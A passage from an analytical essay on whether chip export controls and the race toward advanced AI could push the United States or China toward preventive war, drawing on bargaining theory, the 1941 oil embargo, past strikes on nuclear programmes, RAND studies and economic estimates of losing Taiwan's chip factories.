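These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure the real ones for the United States and China. But the example shows why a slow decline leaves more room for a bargain than a steep one, and why some wars are too destructive to be worth starting, however steep a decline a state expects. Even a state certain to win today would gain only 10 by fighting, so in this example it would never attack if its losses from the war were 9 or more. The losses from a nuclear war would exceed the value of almost any prize.

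A state that fears for its survival will accept a higher cost of war. Suppose the loser suffers an extra harm of 4, whether it loses a war or submits without one. With chances of winning of 0.6 now and 0.3 later, fighting now is worth 6 − (0.4 × 4) − *c*, or 4.4 − *c*. Waiting and then submitting is worth 1 − (0.9 × 4), or −2.6. The state therefore attacks at any cost below 7, instead of 5. This is why Patell and Guest want the United States to promise that China would survive American dominance. If Beijing believed that promise, the extra harm would shrink.

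In the model, victory settles the dispute permanently. An attack that only delays a rival is worth much less, because the attacker fights a war and faces the same decline again a few years later.

### Expectations about trade

Dale Copeland, another political scientist, has applied similar reasoning to trade. Liberals had argued that countries trading heavily have too much to lose from a war, and realists had replied that dependence makes a country insecure and therefore aggressive. In his theory of trade expectations, as Pham and Scholten summarise it, dependence keeps the peace only while leaders expect their access to markets and resources to last. Leaders who expect to lose that access, and whose country would suffer badly without it, are likely to start a war.

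Suppose a country gains 10 if its trade continues and loses 10 if its suppliers cut it off. Leaders who see a 90 per cent chance that trade will continue expect peace to be worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 10) = 8. Leaders who see only a 20 per cent chance expect it to be worth 2 − 8 = −6. If war were worth −3, only the pessimistic leaders would prefer it to peace, even though the country trades just as much in both cases. If the country stood to gain or lose only 1 instead of 10, even they would expect peace to be worth −0.6 and would prefer it to war.

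On this theory, a country becomes dangerous when it still depends heavily on a supply and concludes that it will soon be cut off. China lost legal access to the best AI chips in 2022 and 2023 and has partly adjusted, but it still depends on older Dutch and Japanese lithography machines. By this reasoning, the Match Act, which could stop foreign companies from servicing those machines, might alarm Beijing more than another limit on Nvidia's sales would.

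### The oil embargo on Japan

Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1940 the United States began to limit sales of aviation fuel and the best scrap iron, and that autumn it stopped selling Japan scrap iron altogether. When Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. American oil shipments soon stopped, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile imposed their own restrictions.

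The Japanese navy had enough oil for perhaps two years, and less if it had to fight. In early September Japan's leaders agreed to finish preparing for war by late October while continuing to negotiate. In December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and invaded American and British territories in Asia. It captured the oilfields in the Dutch East Indies early in 1942.

These events fit Copeland's theory well, since Japan had just lost a supply it depended on heavily. They also fit Fearon's. In 1940 Congress had approved an enormous expansion of the American navy. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet, about 70 per cent as strong as the American one in 1941, would be only about 30 per cent as strong by 1944. Those who thought war inevitable concluded that Japan should fight at once.

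Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt wanted a complete embargo. In *Going to War with Japan* (1985), Jonathan Utley argues that Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing and that officials who controlled the frozen money, especially Dean Acheson, turned the freeze into a total ban. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), sees the embargo as more deliberate. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June, and Heinrichs thinks Roosevelt wanted to keep Japan from attacking it from the east.

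They also disagree about how far the embargo caused the war. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) starts with army officers who had concluded from Germany's defeat in 1918 that Japan had to control its own raw materials. Their search for self-sufficiency led to conquest in China, which increased Japan's need for American oil and steel. If Barnhart is right, the embargo may have affected when Japan attacked more than whether it attacked. Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941* (2013) emphasises the leaders' failures. Many of them doubted that Japan could win, but none would take responsibility for a retreat from China that might have restored the oil supply.

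Oil differs from chips in ways that make a Chinese attack less likely. A navy burns its oil, so the embargo gave Japan a rough date after which it could no longer fight. Chips keep working for years, so a Chinese lab that can't buy more can still use the ones it has. China also makes some chips, whereas Japan produced very little oil. And Japan could hope to capture oil wells and use them. Pham and Scholten draw this contrast too, placing the Dutch oilfields among the old-fashioned resources that a conqueror can take, unlike a chip industry that relies on suppliers in many countries.

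The embargo is more useful as an example of how a government can misjudge the pressure it applies. Washington hoped to restrain Japan without a war, and if Utley is right, the officials who enforced the policy made it harsher than the president intended. Officials also have a lot of discretion over the chip controls, because they decide how strictly to apply them to each licence application.

### Whether chokepoints deter war

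*The Chain of Peace*, a 2026 academic study by Pham and Scholten, found that trade still discourages military conflict, but that what countries trade matters more than how much. A country is safest when it supplies something essential that nobody else can make. The study compares an exporter of $10 billion worth of ordinary steel with an exporter of $1 billion worth of lithography optics that its customers cannot replace. The steel exporter is far more vulnerable, because an attacker could buy steel elsewhere.

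They add that Taiwan is safer because TSMC depends on foreign machines and materials. If TSMC could make its best chips using only Taiwanese ones, China would have more reason to invade, because it could capture the whole industry at once and move straight to the leading edge.

This supports Copeland's view that a country with secure access to something it needs has a strong reason to keep the peace. It is weaker evidence about a country that has already lost access. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in any study of trade and war. Governments that expect to fight each other avoid depending on each other, so peaceful countries would trade essential goods even if the trade did nothing to keep them peaceful. And suppliers as hard to replace as ASML are recent, so there are few crises to learn from.

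A threat to withhold chipmaking machines mainly deters a government that wants to use Taiwan's factories. It does less to deter a government that only wants the factories to stop operating, which is the danger Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Japan attacked the countries that were denying it oil. Governments have also used force to deny a rival a technology, most often nuclear weapons. Those attacks are a better guide than Japan's to what Washington might do if the chip controls failed.

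On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Iraq was fighting Iran at the time and did not strike back. The raid succeeded in the short term, since France never rebuilt the reactor. But in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had only been drifting towards a nuclear weapon, and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much more determined programme. That programme continued until the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended it. An attack can thus stop a project but strengthen the victim's wish to complete it. Israel had a better result in Syria, where it bombed a secret reactor in 2007. Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it.

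Iran was a harder target because it had spread its programme over several sites and buried part of it under a mountain. For years its enemies relied on sabotage, including the Stuxnet worm, and on killing its scientists. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and military targets, and the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. President Trump declared the plants destroyed. In an early assessment that was leaked, American military intelligence suggested that the strikes had delayed the programme by only months. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Inspectors could not confirm what had happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

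In 2026 another American and Israeli attack on Iran grew into a regional war, as Charlie Kupchan writes in *The Future of American Strategy*, a collection from the Council on Foreign Relations. Iran attacked ships and mined the Strait of Hormuz, the passage through which much of the world's oil leaves the Persian Gulf. The United States then blockaded Iranian shipping. The strait was still effectively closed in mid-June, according to *The maritime chokepoints that could be worse than Hormuz* (Labh, 2026). Iran had no nuclear weapons and far weaker forces than its attackers, yet it could disrupt trade far beyond its borders. China could do more damage because of its control of rare earths and its position beside Taiwan.

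### When governments held back

In the late 1940s the United States faced a much stronger rival, the Soviet Union. Only the United States had nuclear weapons until August 1949, and some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviets built their own. President Truman never adopted the idea. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, too few to be sure of winning, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. In 1950 NSC-68, a major government strategy paper, rejected preventive war as morally repugnant and unlikely to force a Soviet surrender.

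American officials thought more seriously about attacking China's nuclear programme. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

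State Department analysts had argued that a few Chinese bombs would not greatly change the balance of power and that an attack would probably only delay the bombs. In 1969, during fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react if Moscow bombed China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration opposed the idea, and Moscow did not attack.

The attackers in these cases chose weaker countries that could not respond with nuclear weapons. Governments held back when the rival was powerful or when officials thought they could live with the change. Both reasons for restraint apply to China and the United States today. But in 1964 officials could roughly predict what a few bombs would let China do. Nobody can predict what AI systems far beyond the present ones would let a country do, and a government that believed it was days or weeks from losing everything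 might attack before it knew.

### RAND's four variables

Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at RAND, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examine the political consequences of continued rapid AI progress, without trying to settle whether it will happen. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) summarizes the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, and lists the four factors that Burdette and Demelash think decide whether a state attacks.

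A state is more likely to attack if it expects a change in the balance of power that is large, fast and hard to reverse. A country that is behind in AI can hope to catch up if the technology spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, but not if AI systems rapidly improve themselves and transform the military balance before others can adapt. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so Beijing still has good reason to hope. China is years behind in chips, and that gap would worry it more if each new generation of AI needed vastly more of them.

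A government gains little from an attack that leaves its rival's progress intact. An attack on Taiwan, for example, would not affect the chips already in American data centres. Burdette and Demelash, like Mazarr, recommend protecting data centres, spreading them out and building spare capacity.

The risks of attacking a rival include retaliation and a general war. They are highest for missile strikes and lowest for sabotage that nobody can trace. In a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's volume, Karl Mueller describes three kinds of ways to discourage an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, and rewarding the rival for restraint. Threats of punishment are least useful against secret sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish, whereas protecting the target so that an attack is likely to fail does not depend on identifying the attacker.

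Leaders have more reason to attack if they expect to fight their rival anyway, or expect it to make intolerable demands once it is stronger. Taiwan already gives Beijing and Washington a possible reason for war. The controls may do most of their harm by strengthening these expectations. Beijing already sees the controls as an attempt to contain China, and can take them as a sign of how Washington would behave if it were much more powerful.

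To choose war, a government has to be both pessimistic about the future and fairly optimistic about an attack. In the model of the prize, a large expected fall did not lead to war if fighting would be too damaging, and a strike that brought only a short delay was worth little. The RAND researchers write that leaders who hold both views "might roll the iron dice" if they also thought they could avoid a general war.

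Burdette and Demelash study three scenarios and conclude that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Both versions find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one.

One plausible reason for this difference is that a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and might use it to make an attack cheaper and more effective. Another is that a state that is behind has to attack a stronger rival based on guesses about a technology that does not exist yet. If so, the greater danger may come from the country that the controls help to stay ahead. An American government that had AGI and saw China about to catch up might be more tempted to use force than the Chinese government is now.

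### What leaders believe about AGI

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect it to arrive quickly and give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. Clark therefore treats it as an open question whether officials should be told how powerful AI might become, because those who are convinced may be more willing to start a war.

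In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the same point against the case for a US race to superintelligence. Supporters of a race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a race makes war between great powers more likely, because the losing government would have every reason to stop its rival from winning.

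This is a strong objection to anyone who holds both beliefs and expects China to hold them too, but it is weaker if only Washington holds them. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Their doubts make a Chinese attack less likely for now, but Beijing could change its mind suddenly if American models proved the doubters wrong.

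Another RAND paper, whose abstract appears in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, finds that uncertainty about AGI could either weaken or strengthen the pressure to act. A government may decline to risk a war over something that might never happen, but it may also fear that by the time the evidence is clear, an attack will no longer help.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises give some idea of how such beliefs affect decisions. In them, officials and experts face an AI crisis that threatens American security or the economy and discuss it with someone acting as the national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in the "Two Moonshots" exercise, players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. This matches what Burdette and Demelash expected.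 But the players were not risking a real war, and people already inclined to be aggressive may also be more likely to believe that a lead would be decisive.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of another game, Intelligence Rising, played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Early on, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. This is poor evidence that denial leads to attack, because the moderator asserted the link, but it does show that people who design such games take the danger seriously.

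### Why nuclear powers might still take the risk

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and most politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Missiles might do more damage, but it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power because of research that looks harmless. But the paper also argues that politicians who do not take superintelligence seriously will underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

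They also cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence against their own doubts. In October 1962 the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war because the Soviet Union was placing missiles in Cuba. Rendall and his co-authors think a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, particularly if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

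The Cuban Missile Crisis is a mixed precedent. President Kennedy took an enormous risk, but he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some advisers wanted. The crisis ended with a bargain in which the Soviet Union removed its missiles, the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Each government could see whether the other was removing its missiles, but a promise to stop an AI project would be much harder to check.

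AI could also make it harder for the two governments to agree about who would win a war. Such disagreement is Fearon's other main explanation for why bargaining fails, and it arises because each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems are harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of their abilities are unreliable. One country might also have secretly broken into the other's military networks. Both could then enter a war expecting to win.

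Fearon doubts that AGI would change the nuclear balance much. In his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND volume, he argues that even a state with AGI could not count on destroying all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or on stopping every missile fired in return. The attacker could not test such a strike realistically beforehand, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off computer networks. A country that fell far behind economically could therefore still prevent an invasion. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

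If Fearon is right, neither government needs to start a war to survive the other's success in AI. In the model, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind keeps a minimum of security that its rival cannot take away, so it has less extra harm to fear. Mueller cautions that leaders act on what they believe. A Chinese leader who wrongly thought that American AI was about to make China's nuclear weapons useless could still attack.

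## What the destruction of chip factories would do

A war over Taiwan would probably stop the island's chip factories, whether missiles hit them, a *Broken Nest* device wrecked them or the power failed. Customers could recover from a stoppage of a few weeks, but recovery would take years if the war ruined the machines and scattered the people who run them.

### Why fabs stop easily and take years to replace

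Fabs make chips in clean rooms, where fans and filters keep the air thousands of times cleaner than outside air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. They also need a constant supply of electricity, very pure water and special gases. When the power fails, even briefly, many of the wafers in production become worthless, and technicians have to check and readjust the machines before restarting them. Since a wafer spends months in the fab, customers can face shortages long after the power returns.

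Company statements after five accidents give an idea of how long recovery takes.

| Accident | Time until output was back to normal |
|---|---|
| Earthquake in Taiwan, April 2024 (TSMC) | About three days |
| Power cut of 13 minutes in Japan, June 2019 (Toshiba Memory) | About a month |
| Winter storm and power cut in Texas, February 2021 (Samsung) | About six weeks |
| Fire in Japan, March 2021 (Renesas) | About three months |
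| Earthquake in Japan, March 2011 (Renesas, same site) | About six months |

TSMC recovered quickly in 2024 because its buildings and nearly all its machines survived. The 2021 fire at Renesas, a Japanese company that makes chips for cars, burned only about 600 square metres but ruined 23 machines. Replacing them took months, even though toolmakers hurried to help. Each time, the rest of the world's chip industry was working normally. Even so, *The Endless Chip War* (Kumar, 2026) lists the 2011 earthquake among the events that caused wider chip shortages.

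No accident has destroyed a whole leading-edge fab, so nobody knows exactly how long it would take to replace one. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, with its Taiwanese engineers on hand and its suppliers undisturbed. The supply of extreme ultraviolet machines would also limit rebuilding. ASML delivered 44 of them in 2024, and TSMC owns well over a hundred. At that rate, replacing a hundred would take more than two years of ASML's entire output. Governments would spend heavily to speed this up, but they could not quickly train engineers to replace any who had died or fled.

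### Estimates of the economic loss

In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, hired the consultancy McKinsey to study the effects of losing Taiwan's chip supply. According to Mickle, in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, McKinsey estimated in a confidential report that American output would fall by 11 per cent, or $2.5 trillion, about twice the fall in the 2008 recession, and Chinese output by 16 per cent, or $2.8 trillion.

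In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics published a more detailed estimate of the losses from a year-long blockade of Taiwan and from a year-long war between the United States and China (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2026). The Institute for Economics and Peace, on its website Vision of Humanity, puts the world's loss from a blockade at about half of Bloomberg's figure, but Taiwan's loss at about three times Bloomberg's figure for Taiwan. For a war, the institute estimates a total loss of $10 trillion, close to Bloomberg's $10.6 trillion.

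| Fall in output in the first year | World | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Taiwan's chips (industry study) | – | 11% | 16% | – |
| Blockade (Institute for Economics and Peace) | 2.8% | – | 7% | Nearly 40% |
| Blockade (Bloomberg Economics) | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| War (Bloomberg Economics) | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% | 40% |

The American loss is larger in the industry study than in Bloomberg's war scenario, even though the industry study considers only missing chips. McKinsey's method is not public, but the consultants probably assumed that more of the economy would stop without chips. Bloomberg's economists assume that an industry's output falls in proportion to its chip supply. A blockade would remove 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips (the ones that calculate rather than store data) and 31 per cent of the less advanced ones. The economists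 therefore assume that production falls by 60 per cent for smartphones and similar electronics, and by 30 per cent for cars and household appliances.

This assumption matters about as much as the choice between a blockade and a war. Bloomberg calculates that the world's loss in a war would exceed 15 per cent if every industry that uses chips stopped completely. But manufacturers could lose less than Bloomberg expects by redesigning products or saving scarce chips for the most valuable ones. Bloomberg also expects stocks of chips to run out within weeks, whereas the industry study found that many of the biggest American technology companies could operate for several months.

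The war figure includes much more than the loss of chips. Bloomberg also assumes that China stops exporting its own chips, that American trade with China ends, that ports across East Asia lose capacity and that financial markets panic. The industries that use chips directly produce 5.3 per cent of world output, and none loses more than 75 per cent of its production, so their losses account for at most 4 of the 9.6 percentage points. The rest comes from losses at their suppliers, lost trade and the market panic. Destroying the factories alone would therefore reduce world output by less than the whole war would, and Bloomberg's blockade figure is a better estimate of the effect of losing the chips.

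Other estimates measure revenue, trade and prices. The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees* cites the research firm Rhodium Group, which found that a blockade could cost chip-using industries $1.6 trillion a year in revenue. This figure is not comparable with a fall in national output, because revenue counts the full price of a car, including parts that other companies made. Rhodium Group also warns that banks would stop financing trade with China for fear of sanctions, and that this could disrupt more than $270 billion in trade before any government imposed sanctions. ITIF (2025), the think tank that Castro heads, cites a working paper from the US International Trade Commission in which a major disruption raises the American price of logic chips by 59 per cent.

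A later Bloomberg study, described in TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026), puts the world's loss from a war at a little over 8 per cent and the European Union's at about $2 trillion. Germany would suffer most within the EU because its manufacturers depend on Taiwanese chips and Chinese rare earths.

Bloomberg's and the institute's estimates cover only one year, which suits a blockade better than the destruction of the fabs. Bloomberg thinks fabs that survived a blockade might need months to resume exports. If the fabs were destroyed, losses would continue into a second and third year, shrinking as factories elsewhere expanded, so a one-year figure understates the total. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes from a tabletop exercise that the United States would then generally have no good options, because having spare factories ready requires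 years of earlier investment.

### What would happen to AI

The AI industry would keep running after the factories were destroyed, and its computing power would grow at first. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were running. The other 4 million were in transit to data centres or awaiting installation. If Taiwan's production had stopped then, installing these chips would still have increased the computing power in use by about a quarter over the next few months.

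After that, growth would depend on how much production survived elsewhere. Suppose the world has a stock *S* of AI computing power and expects to add *A* in the coming year, but only a fraction *f* of the new chips can still be made. The stock then grows by *f* × *A*/*S*. The stock tripled in 2025, so additions were twice the stock at the start of the year. If expected additions were again twice the stock but only one chip in twenty could still be made, the stock would grow by 0.05 × 2, or 10 per cent, instead of 200 per cent.

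One in twenty is a guess, but the true fraction would be small at first. TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Chips made in Arizona still need packaging in Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025. Nvidia's newest system also uses 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Samsung and Intel could take over some of the work, but only after customers adapted their designs.

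The leading labs could keep growing for a while by taking chips from everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing power running at the end of 2025. From 20 per cent, their share could grow at most fivefold. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power every year, and at that pace the two companies would reach the limit in about 14 months. They have probably grown faster than the rest of the industry since the end of 2025, which would leave them less time. They would also have to outbid Google and Meta, which own about a third of the world's AI computing power and want it for themselves.

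Labs could still improve their models with a fixed number of chips by developing better algorithms, but they would have to choose more often between training a new model and serving customers. Investors might also lose confidence. The Straits Times carried a warning in April 2026 that a serious disruption in Taiwan would bring the American AI investment boom "screeching to a halt". Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3 per cent of American output, and without new chips companies would have nothing to spend much of that money on. Bloomberg's estimate of the American loss excludes most of these effects.

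### Whether the United States or China would lose more

The United States would lose far more AI growth than China, but it would start with a far larger stock of AI chips. Epoch AI expected the world's stock to roughly triple again in 2026, to about 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has 72 per cent of the chips added since 2022 and China has 10 per cent. If the same shares apply to the whole stock, the United States would have about 43 million H100-equivalents and China about 6 million.

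Suppose Taiwan's production then stopped, American computing power stayed at 43 million, and China added only what Huawei made. Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, so it would be under 1.6 million even if Nvidia had supplied all 40 million of the year's additions. At 1.6 million a year, China would need 23 years to close the gap of 37 million. If Huawei instead doubled its output every year, to 3.2 million in 2027, 6.4 million in 2028 and so on, China would catch up in the fourth year.

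China would probably need more than four years to catch up. Much of Huawei's recent production used dies that TSMC had made, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona fabs would presumably also add some chips to the American supply within four years. China might catch up sooner if many American chips wore out, though their owners would have good reason to keep old ones running.

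An attack on Taiwan's factories would thus give China time to catch up, but not a lead. It would also hurt the Chinese economy more than the American one. This holds in every estimate that covers both countries, and Epoch AI calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Chinese factories put Taiwanese chips into phones, computers and cars for the whole world. The Chinese government would have to value a delay in American AI very highly to accept this economic damage.

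### If China lost its factories instead

Attacks on Chinese chip plants would barely affect the world's AI industry, because Huawei's share of production is so small, but they would greatly affect China's own. China could then get new chips only from Nvidia and other foreign suppliers, whose sales Washington controls. China would also rebuild more slowly than Taiwan would, because the government that had bombed the plants would press the Netherlands and Japan not to send new machines.

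Losing China's older chips would hurt the world much more than losing its AI chips. About two-thirds of all chips use technology that dates from before 2005, according to Kumar, a professor who has spent two decades in the industry. These older chips control brakes, power supplies and washing machines. By Bloomberg's count, China has 32 per cent of the world's capacity to make them, slightly more than Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects almost half of all new capacity over three to five years to be Chinese. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a report by a commission that advises Congress, warns that the United States may soon depend on Chinese chips for many kinds of electronic devices.

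An attacker could try to spare the plants that make older chips, but SMIC makes both older and newer chips, and Samsung and TSMC also have factories in China. China could retaliate by withholding supplies from American chipmakers, so a strike meant to slow Chinese AI could also slow American chip production. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China. China also has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

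### What the 2026 Iran war showed about gas and helium

The Iran war, which began in late February 2026, unintentionally tested Taiwan's chip industry, because a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Gas generated nearly 48 per cent of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, and Qatar, which ships its gas through the strait, supplied about a third of the island's liquefied gas, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan’s energy resilience*. Taiwan had 11 days' supply in storage.

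Despite the closure of the strait, Taiwan had avoided blackouts as of late July, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). It bought gas at roughly twice the pre-war price, and in April the United States became its largest supplier. Taiwan's economy minister had correctly ruled out power rationing on 3 March, as Shan and Khan (2026) reported in *No power rationing required*. After his statement, Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* still warned that the closure was days away from crippling Taiwan's chipmakers.

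Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) explains why the fabs were unlikely to stop. TSMC used about 8 per cent of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, but its power bill was only about $3 billion, less than 3 per cent of its revenue. Epoch AI estimated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip production. Fabs also use helium to cool wafers. The Gulf produces about a third of the world's supply, but chipmakers could outbid most other buyers for the rest.

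The shortage also lasted a long time. According to ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, only a handful of ships a day were leaving the Gulf in July, when the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, announced a blockade at the entrance to the Red Sea. Taiwan brought forward its winter fuel planning, but *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) found that domestic supplies were still stable.

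This is good evidence that Taiwan's chip industry can survive a distant energy crisis, but little evidence that it could survive a blockade of Taiwan itself. Taiwan could buy its way through the crisis because tankers could still reach its ports. If China stopped the tankers, Taiwan could not import gas at any price, and its stored gas would last less than two weeks at normal use. The government could stretch it by burning more coal and cutting off other customers, but keeping the fabs running would then mean taking power from homes and hospitals. Taiwan plans to double its storage to 24 days by 2027, which would still be less than the month's worth that South Korea stores.

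In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned that an interruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the concern and said the supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The experience of the Iran war supports the ministry's view, but a blockade would be a far harder test.

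### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iran also sent drones to attack data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services, the world's largest cloud company, as Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* recounts. Epoch AI adds that the attacks interrupted Amazon's services and that Iran also struck an Oracle data centre. These data centres were not built for AI, but Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a huge AI data centre under construction for OpenAI.

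Before Iran attacked data centres, Russia and Ukraine had both treated them as strategic targets from the start of their war, according to the Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans*. Delaney argued that a missile strike on a nuclear-armed state's civilian data centres would break with all accepted conduct. The Gulf attacks do not contradict this, because Bahrain and the Emirates have no nuclear weapons and Iran was already at war. But the attacks suggest that once a war has begun, commanders will regard data centres much like power stations and ports.

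Unlike an attack on a fab, a successful attack on an AI data centre would destroy chips already in use, but the owner could order replacements as long as the fabs kept working. If a war destroyed both fabs and data centres, the victim could not replace the chips it had lost.

### Deaths, pollution and the law of war

Economic estimates leave out the people in and around the factories. The factories run day and night, and TSMC's oldest site is in a science park beside Hsinchu, a city of about 450,000. Chip factories hold large amounts of acids, solvents and toxic or flammable gases. In peacetime, safety systems and firefighters keep accidents small, though a fire at a Japanese chip plant in 2020 burned for about three days. In a war, firefighters might not arrive, and smoke and contaminated water could reach the surrounding districts. A blockade would endanger people across Taiwan, which imports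 about 95 per cent of its energy.

The fighting itself would kill many more people. In 2023 researchers at CSIS ran 24 war games of a Chinese invasion, and in a typical one about 3,200 American troops died in the first three weeks. Taiwanese and Chinese losses were also heavy, and the researchers did not count civilian deaths.

The main rules on attacking industry are in the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined and the United States has signed but never ratified. Armed forces may attack an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Even then, they must call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians and civilian property to be excessive compared with that advantage.

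A plant that supplies chips for missiles would probably be a lawful target during a war. A leading-edge fab is a harder case because it mostly makes processors for phones and commercial data centres. An attacker might argue that AI chips will strengthen the enemy's forces in a few years, but such a distant military benefit is hard to call definite, as the law requires. The United States takes a broader view than most countries and treats some industries that sustain a war effort economically as lawful targets. The Red Cross and many lawyers reject this view because almost any profitable factory helps to pay for a war.

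Lawyers also disagree about how much distant harm an attacker must count. Deaths from a chemical leak clearly count, but it is less clear whether a commander must consider harm to patients on another continent whose hospital cannot replace its scanners. Taiwan would face fewer legal obstacles to destroying its own factories, because these rules mainly restrict what armed forces do to an enemy, though it would still have to protect people nearby. In peacetime, a strike on a rival's fabs or data centres would normally violate the United Nations Charter's ban on using force, whatever the buildings contained.

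### The risk of nuclear war

Bloomberg's economists assume that neither the United States nor China attacks the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. They say a real war would carry significant risks of both homeland attacks and nuclear use. Strikes on Chinese fabs would violate the first assumption, since the plants are in or near cities such as Shanghai and Beijing.

China has about 600 nuclear warheads and says it will never use them first. But Chinese commanders who saw American missiles coming could not be sure whether the missiles were aimed at chip plants or at China's nuclear forces. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that even a conventional American campaign could make Beijing fear for its nuclear arsenal and consider using it before it was lost.

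Another set of CSIS war games, published in 2024 as *Confronting Armageddon*, examined when players would use nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan. The pressure to use them was greatest when China's invasion was failing and the players representing Beijing feared that defeat would bring down the Communist Party. Destroying Taiwan's factories would probably not cause such a crisis by itself. But if the war was already failing, it would add an economic collapse in China when the country's leaders most needed to show some gain from the war.

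## Could the United States and China keep an agreement?

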